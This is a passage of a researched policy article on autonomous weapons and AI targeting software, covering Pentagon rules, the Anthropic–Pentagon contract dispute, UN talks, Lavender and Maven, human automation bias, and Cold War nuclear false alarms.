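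An attack drone of this kind lacks most of the features that make close defence acceptable. It leaves the area its own side controls and searches for vehicles or soldiers among things that may look similar. The vehicles usually have people inside. Once jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot stop the attack, even if the manual requires human control. A smaller search area and a shorter flight reduce the danger by limiting what else the drone might find.

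### What the Pentagon's directive permits

American policy allows weapons that select their own targets, but Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some of them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve these weapons before formal development. Fielding requires a second approval, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

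The U.S. Department of Defense tells these officials to verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Lawyers must also review the weapon, and senior officials must review it again if its algorithms, targets or environment change substantially.

| Weapon and use | Senior review |
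| --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a crewed vehicle, ship or occupied base from a sudden or massed attack by engaging materiel | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends deployed drones or uncrewed vessels by engaging materiel | No |
| Autonomous system that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people as targets | Yes, twice |

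The exemptions follow the reasoning behind the Phalanx: there is little time to react, a person supervises the weapon and the target is an object. But materiel, meaning military equipment, includes aircraft with crews. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode appears to qualify for the exemption, although Patriot has killed friendly airmen. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review.

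The directive does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. A commander might meet its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by choosing the area, the time and the type of target before launch. The directive also says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not avoiding all risk by never engaging. This in effect sets a threshold for firing, but the directive does not give a number for it.

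The public knows little about how the review works in practice. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need", according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. When DefenseScoop (2023) later asked about reviews under the updated directive, the Pentagon declined to say which weapons had gone through one. Congress has since included a provision on notification of waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the United States did not appear to be authorising the deployment of offensive fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon had not said so directly. It knew of no reports to the contrary.

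### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It set a 90-day deadline, 3 September, for updating Directive 3000.09 and also requires annual reviews. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to publish one, so the directive's 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules.

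The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, while ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable and that commanders remain accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Having a person on the loop could meet that definition, and so could withdrawing a faulty weapon after its first bad attack.

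A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Patriot deaths show why this question concerns the safety of a military's own forces as well as civilians. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, proposes that the revision cover more than drones and missiles by treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, which could bring tools that only nominate targets under the directive.

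In Congress, the House version of the defence bill is less specific than the Senate draft and leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association. The association described final passage of the Senate rules as uncertain.

The Pentagon may not have enough staff to carry out the rules it already has. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported on an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. The department's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The working council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division does not approve autonomous weapons, but the directive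 relies on the plan to define what robust AI means and how developers should achieve it.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth drew on the experience of Ukraine, where he thought the advantage came more from adapting quickly than from any one type of drone. The command would both buy and use equipment, so that soldiers, engineers and companies could change designs in short cycles. Each service would also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

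The command is not yet a working headquarters. A planning team called Project Agincourt set out a schedule in a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to consult Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the memo suggests that the defense secretary could delegate his existing powers if no legislation passes.

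Militaries benefit from adapting drones quickly, since a drone that worked last month may be useless against new jamming. If engineers change the target-recognition software every few weeks, though, somebody has to decide each time whether the change is substantial enough to need new approval. Reviewing few of these changes would let the command move faster, but a series of small changes could produce a weapon very different from the one officials approved.

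### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies have also tried to set limits. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept any lawful military use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens under its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a sign that the department was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and a legal battle followed.

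Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about who should have the final say over the military's use of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become necessary for national defence but said that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But the Pentagon held that elected leaders, the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses a tool it has bought, and that no supplier should be able to veto an operation.

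NSPM-11 largely adopts that position. It directs agencies to make sure no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to temporary waivers. Nguyen and Horowitz, at the Council on Foreign Relations, describe the contract rule as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute.

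The first requirement makes military sense, because a unit could be in serious danger if a supplier switched off its software during a battle. But a limit agreed before a contract begins is different from a remote off switch. A supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails, and its refusal can be useful evidence about safety. Company limits are still a weak basis for public policy, because they cover only one firm's products, the firm can change them, and a government can buy from another supplier.

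### The UN talks

Governments have discussed international limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons, but it does not cover nuclear arms. An expert group spent three years on possible rules and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations meeting. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, counted 156 states supporting a General Assembly resolution that urged the convention's members to complete the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiations.

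The convention's review conference in November 2026 fell short of that. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for a binding treaty within a year. Decisions require consensus, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to develop, "by consensus", an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that the talks will continue until 2028. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

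Supporters of a treaty argue the existing laws of war assume that a person judges each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of these weapons will probably not know exactly who or what they will strike. A commander may therefore struggle to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, and a court may struggle to hold anyone responsible. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Others, such as the Phalanx gun, could still be used under human supervision and with limits on their targets, location and duration of use.

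Opponents reply that the laws of war already cover every weapon and that commanders remain responsible for what they launch. The United States has preferred the term "human judgment" to "human control", since a person can exercise judgment in advance without steering the weapon. In *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the Lieber Institute contrasts this position with that of states seeking binding language on judgment and control throughout a weapon's life. American officials have also argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. The Vincennes case gives that argument some support, because 290 people died after humans misread good data. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that some defence leaders think the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

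Verification is a harder problem for a treaty's supporters. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's command may look the same as one that attacks by itself, and a software setting could turn one into the other. A treaty could require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, though states at war would be reluctant to share those records. A rule that is hard to verify can still influence what armies buy, how they train and what their lawyers approve.

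States that want binding rules could also leave the consensus process, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did before concluding treaties in 1997 and 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably have to start without them too.

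## What changes when machines propose targets for a whole campaign?

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons do not cover software that only proposes targets, as Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) points out. Headquarters already use such software to plan thousands of strikes, with a person approving each one.

### From sensor data to an approved target

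Target-recommendation software starts by matching reports from different sources that concern the same person or place, a step called data fusion. Suppose a satellite photographs trucks beside a warehouse, a drone films men unloading crates there, and a listening post picks up military radio traffic from the same street. The software links the three reports to the warehouse and scores how closely the site resembles known ammunition depots. It then adds the warehouse to a list ranked by score or by military value. An officer reviews the entry, and a commander approves or rejects it. Some programs also suggest which aircraft and bomb to use.

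Somebody has to choose the score at which a person or building goes on the target list. A lower cut-off adds targets with weaker evidence behind them, so the error rate usually rises as the list grows.

Even if the error rate stays fixed, volume matters. If the software proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then the number of wrong targets that get approved is

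N × e × (1 − c)

Reviewers have limited hours, so a larger N also leaves less time for each target and tends to lower c. In the invented example below, ten reviewers each work ten hours a day.

| | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong targets proposed (10%) | 10 | 100 |
| Review time per target | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Share of errors caught (assumed) | 80% | 30% |
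| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 70 |
| Wrong targets approved if the software's error rate is halved | 1 | 35 |

Ten times as many targets lead to 35 times as many wrongful approvals. Software that makes half as many errors per target can still cause much more harm if the headquarters uses it to strike ten times as often.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known figures for such a system come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli program called Lavender in the magazines +972 and Local Call. The AI Incident Database archives his investigation in *‘Lavender’* (2024). His sources, Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets.

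Lavender marked 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, according to the sources quoted by Common Dreams. Longreads (2024) reproduces two more of their figures: the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing. Taken together, these figures imply that

- about 3,700 of the people on the list were there by mistake (37,000 × 0.1);
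- reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours (37,000 × 20 seconds), so one officer working eight hours a day could finish it in 26 days;
- spending half an hour on each person instead would take 18,500 hours, or 90 times as long.

The figure of 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because Israel did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and a strike on a home could also kill the target's family and neighbours.

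The sources said officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was male. One said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a suspect had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". These people are all male, so the check would not have caught these mistakes. In the formula, c would be close to zero for the most common type of error, however carefully the officer looked.

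The Israeli military rejected this account in a response to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage.

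Abraham's sources and the IDF disagree on whether officers had to check Lavender's results properly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems, but says the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

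Policy also affected the length of the list. According to Fortune (2024), before October 2023 Israel allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. If junior members also become targets, officers have far more people to find and a stronger reason to let software find them.

### Maven and the 2026 war with Iran

American officials speak more openly about their own system. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find possible targets in drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications in a single picture. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven also works out which unit is best placed to strike a target and drafts a plan of attack (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays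 Major Role in the War on Iran*). A commander can go from target to attack plan by clicking on a screen. After a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post figure that American forces, with AI's help, hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the strikes.

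Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds. He said the tools helped leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy could react.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer on each because several teams can work at once and planners had chosen many of the fixed targets long before the war. Press accounts also conflict on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model connected to Maven before the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) says that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that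 language models are still far from being able to make targeting decisions.

Finding targets faster did not bring a quick victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Software can rank 1,000 depots by importance even if no one has asked whether destroying them would end the war.

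### Did AI play a part in the Minab school strike?

On the first morning of the war, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had been part of the base until Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago.

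The evidence that the United States was responsible for the school strike in Iran is strong. In March, an American official said a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). President Trump, however, said in June that he did not think it was "us". Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

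Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The building was on an American target list, and planners may have mistaken it for a military site, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). An analyst had noticed in 2019 that it had become a school. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

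Accounts of AI's role conflict. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts, saying the compound was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades, while AI was mostly helping to find unknown or moving targets. But O'Connor writes that later reports attributed the strike to over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Klare mentions an AI-generated target list in his account of the preliminary assessment but concludes that AI's role is unclear.

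Both explanations could be partly true. Maven may have processed the strike without having proposed the target. If so, the software gathered information from many sources but didn't show the one note that mattered, because nobody had connected the software to the database containing it. Faster planning also leaves less time to discover an old mistake before the attack.

### Does human approval catch the machine's errors?

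In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to a machine's advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, and some then received advice said to come from either a human analyst or an algorithm. They could change their answer afterwards. The experimenters also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

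People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be. A short course on AI might therefore make an officer more likely to accept bad advice if it teaches what the software can do but not how it fails.

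Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, deliberately gave participants worthless advice about whether to fire. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label of one image and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

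Both experiments tested members of the public, who had no military training and faced no real consequences. Officers may be more careful, but they may also be tired and under pressure to keep up the pace of a campaign. Training can add to the problem, as it did for the Patriot crews in 2003.

Deferring to a machine can also be sensible. If software is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who overrules the software whenever they disagree lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. Reviewers improve the result only if they know something the software does not, or can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The people who checked the Minab compound apparently had neither advantage. Albergotti's sources said that, without comparing old and new satellite images, the reviewers had little reason to doubt that it was a military site.

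### Can targeting software protect civilians?

People made deadly targeting mistakes long before Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recalls a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another American strike in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Software could check every proposed target against maps, business directories and recent satellite images, and send any mismatch to an analyst. This might have worked in Minab, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

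That is a good argument for software that looks for reasons not to strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same mistakes faster. Automated checks also need reliable data. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, said its staff had been updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites until Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office.

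There is little evidence so far that targeting software has reduced civilian deaths. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, which come from Airwars:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
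| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

These figures do not show that Maven caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before, and lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve them. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures still count against the claim that the software made the campaign safer, though the toll might have been even higher without it. Palantir says its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

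Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven worked as designed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Detecting the vehicle could not establish who was inside it.

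### Who decides when a person approves a list

In the Lavender account, people made the most important decisions before any name reached the officer who approved the strike. They had already chosen the cut-off score, accepted a 10% error rate and allowed 20-second reviews. In the American system, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it before the Minab strike. An officer who approves targets under such conditions is formally in the loop but decides very little.

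A military could find out from its own records whether approval is more than a formality. If an audit shows that 10% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, then nine out of ten errors get through even if every rejection is correct. Reviewers could also reject the right number of targets but pick the wrong ones, so investigators would have to examine what the strikes hit as well. Lewis considers that checking more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

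## What do false nuclear alarms show about letting a machine decide?

The staff who reviewed the Minab school's entry apparently had no second source to check it against. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, American missile-warning crews could compare their computer displays with data that came directly from satellites and radars.

Four American command posts shared responsibility for missile warning at the time. NORAD analysed sensor data in Colorado and sent the results to the Pentagon's command center, a backup center in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, described three levels of conference call between the posts. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at unusual data. A threat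 assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. Screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The system automatically sent the warning to the other command posts, as designed.

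Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was a simulation, so they began alert procedures. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors, which were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers there noticed contradictions within 60 seconds, and a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way at eight minutes.

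By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, the latter without him. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown's memo says that no nuclear force raised its alert level. Brown had a reason to reassure Carter, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved.

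The cause of the alarm is unclear, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the military installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

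### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next alarms came from a different part of the system, the messages NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The fault returned on 3 June at about 2:25 a.m. Eastern time. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) pieced together the sequence from declassified documents that do not always agree.

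| Minutes after the first display | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD tells SAC that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
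| 24 | The Pentagon convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), officers recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts' screens disagreed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that at one point a screen showed 220 missiles as having already hit.

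NORAD's own screen never showed the false attack it was sending to everyone else, because the screen's data took a different route. Engineers ran the same equipment again to reproduce the error, and it reappeared on 6 June. A software change they had installed to catch it did not work in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

NORAD then changed the format of the line-check messages and added a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

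### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet alarm of 1983 originated in a sensor, so the crew could not rule it out by checking the satellite data. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new network of satellites. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system that year to extend warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. The system reported one American missile launch, then a second, and eventually five.

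Sunlight probably caused the alarm, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite lined up, and high clouds could then reflect enough infrared light to look like a rocket's exhaust. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same fields from a very different angle, where the same reflection could not reach it.

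Petrov had about ten minutes to judge the warning, according to Russia Matters, and he reported it as a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he doubted the new satellites. Ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today, but that was weak evidence at first because they could detect missiles only several minutes after the satellites could.

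Many accounts say Petrov kept the warning from reaching Moscow, but Russia Matters says the alerts went to the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues think this is possible because Petrov remembered staff officers calling him for more information. At least three levels of command were above his bunker, and Soviet plans at the time appear to have required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before a launch. Petrov made the right decision under great pressure, but a different decision would not necessarily have started a war.

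### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large four-stage rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. To Russian radar operators, it looked like the possible start of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin later said that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, the Russian equivalent of the American president's "football". Russian forces reportedly remained on high alert for about eight minutes, until tracking showed the rocket moving away from Russia. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch.

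The Russian radars had correctly detected a large rocket. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The evidence about the Russian response is weaker than the evidence about the American alarms because it comes mainly from Yeltsin and other Russian officials, so it is hard to know how seriously they took the threat.

### How common were lesser alarms?

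Hart and Goldwater published official counts for the 18 months that included the American alarms.

| Conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers examined a possible threat to North America about once every four days. The routine conferences all had a physical cause, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket or a change in a sensor's position. NORAD's staff thought that computers and communications equipment also sent out false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980. GAO counts the 6 June alarm as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm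 did not reach that level.

The other two threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the call, thought he had four or five minutes left to act. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he wrote that the duty officer should technically have called in the defense secretary and the national security adviser. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

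In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired missiles from a submarine during training, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, when they established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). False events were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

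### Why an accurate system still gives mostly false alarms

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system will produce more false alarms than real ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The large number of false alarms therefore does not prove that the sensors were bad.

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

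More generally, let q be the daily chance of an attack, d the share of attacks that the system detects and f the daily chance of a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

An alarm that is 1% likely to be real falls below even the ship's 3% firing threshold in the earlier example. It falls far below the threshold for nuclear retaliation, which was 80% or 99%, depending on how much harm waiting would do.

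A second sensor makes a large difference if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, both sensors would detect 98 of the 100 attacks, and both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. About 98 of every 99 joint alarms, or 98.99%, would then be real. That is well above the 80% threshold and just short of the 99% one, which is 99.01% before rounding. However, a system that waits for both sensors misses two attacks in 100 instead of one.

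Most of this gain disappears if the sensors can fail for the same reason. The table shows the effect of a fault that triggers both at once.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms due to a shared fault | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
| --- | --- |
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

In June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed an attack, but the same minicomputer supplied the numbers for both, so the second screen was hardly any evidence that the first was right. The satellites and radars were a useful check because their data did not pass through that minicomputer.

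The one-in-a-million daily chance of attack is an invented figure, and the results depend heavily on it. If a crisis raised that chance to one in 1,000, a single sensor's alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. But nobody can measure the chance of attack, and frightened leaders may overestimate it. The assumed false-alarm rate is also much lower than the rate in 1979 and 1980, when there was a threat assessment conference about every 137 days. At that rate, with the original chance of attack, only about one alarm in 7,400 would be real.

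False alarms also affect how people respond to the next warning. In 1980, the Department of Defense worried that a series of false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real attack.

### Did human judgement save the world?

People often conclude from these alarms that a human must make the final decision, because humans understand things that machines do not. Petrov's case supports this. The Soviet computer could classify a flash of infrared light, but it had no information about how the United States would probably start a war.

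But Petrov's reasoning would have failed in November 1979, because the display of 1,400 missiles was meant to imitate the kind of massive attack he expected. His rule could also fail in a real war that began with a few missiles aimed at a country's leaders. The 1979 alarm was exposed by comparing the display with data from satellites and radars, which showed no sign of an attack, and a computer can make that comparison too.

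Programmers could also write a check for each of the officers' three reasons for doubt in June 1980, and NORAD did automate some checks afterwards. These cases are therefore strong evidence against letting a machine launch on one unconfirmed warning, but weaker evidence against a machine that must compare several sources. The best argument here for keeping people in the decision is that they rejected a false warning caused by a fault no programmer had anticipated. The fix that programmers then wrote for that fault failed three days later.

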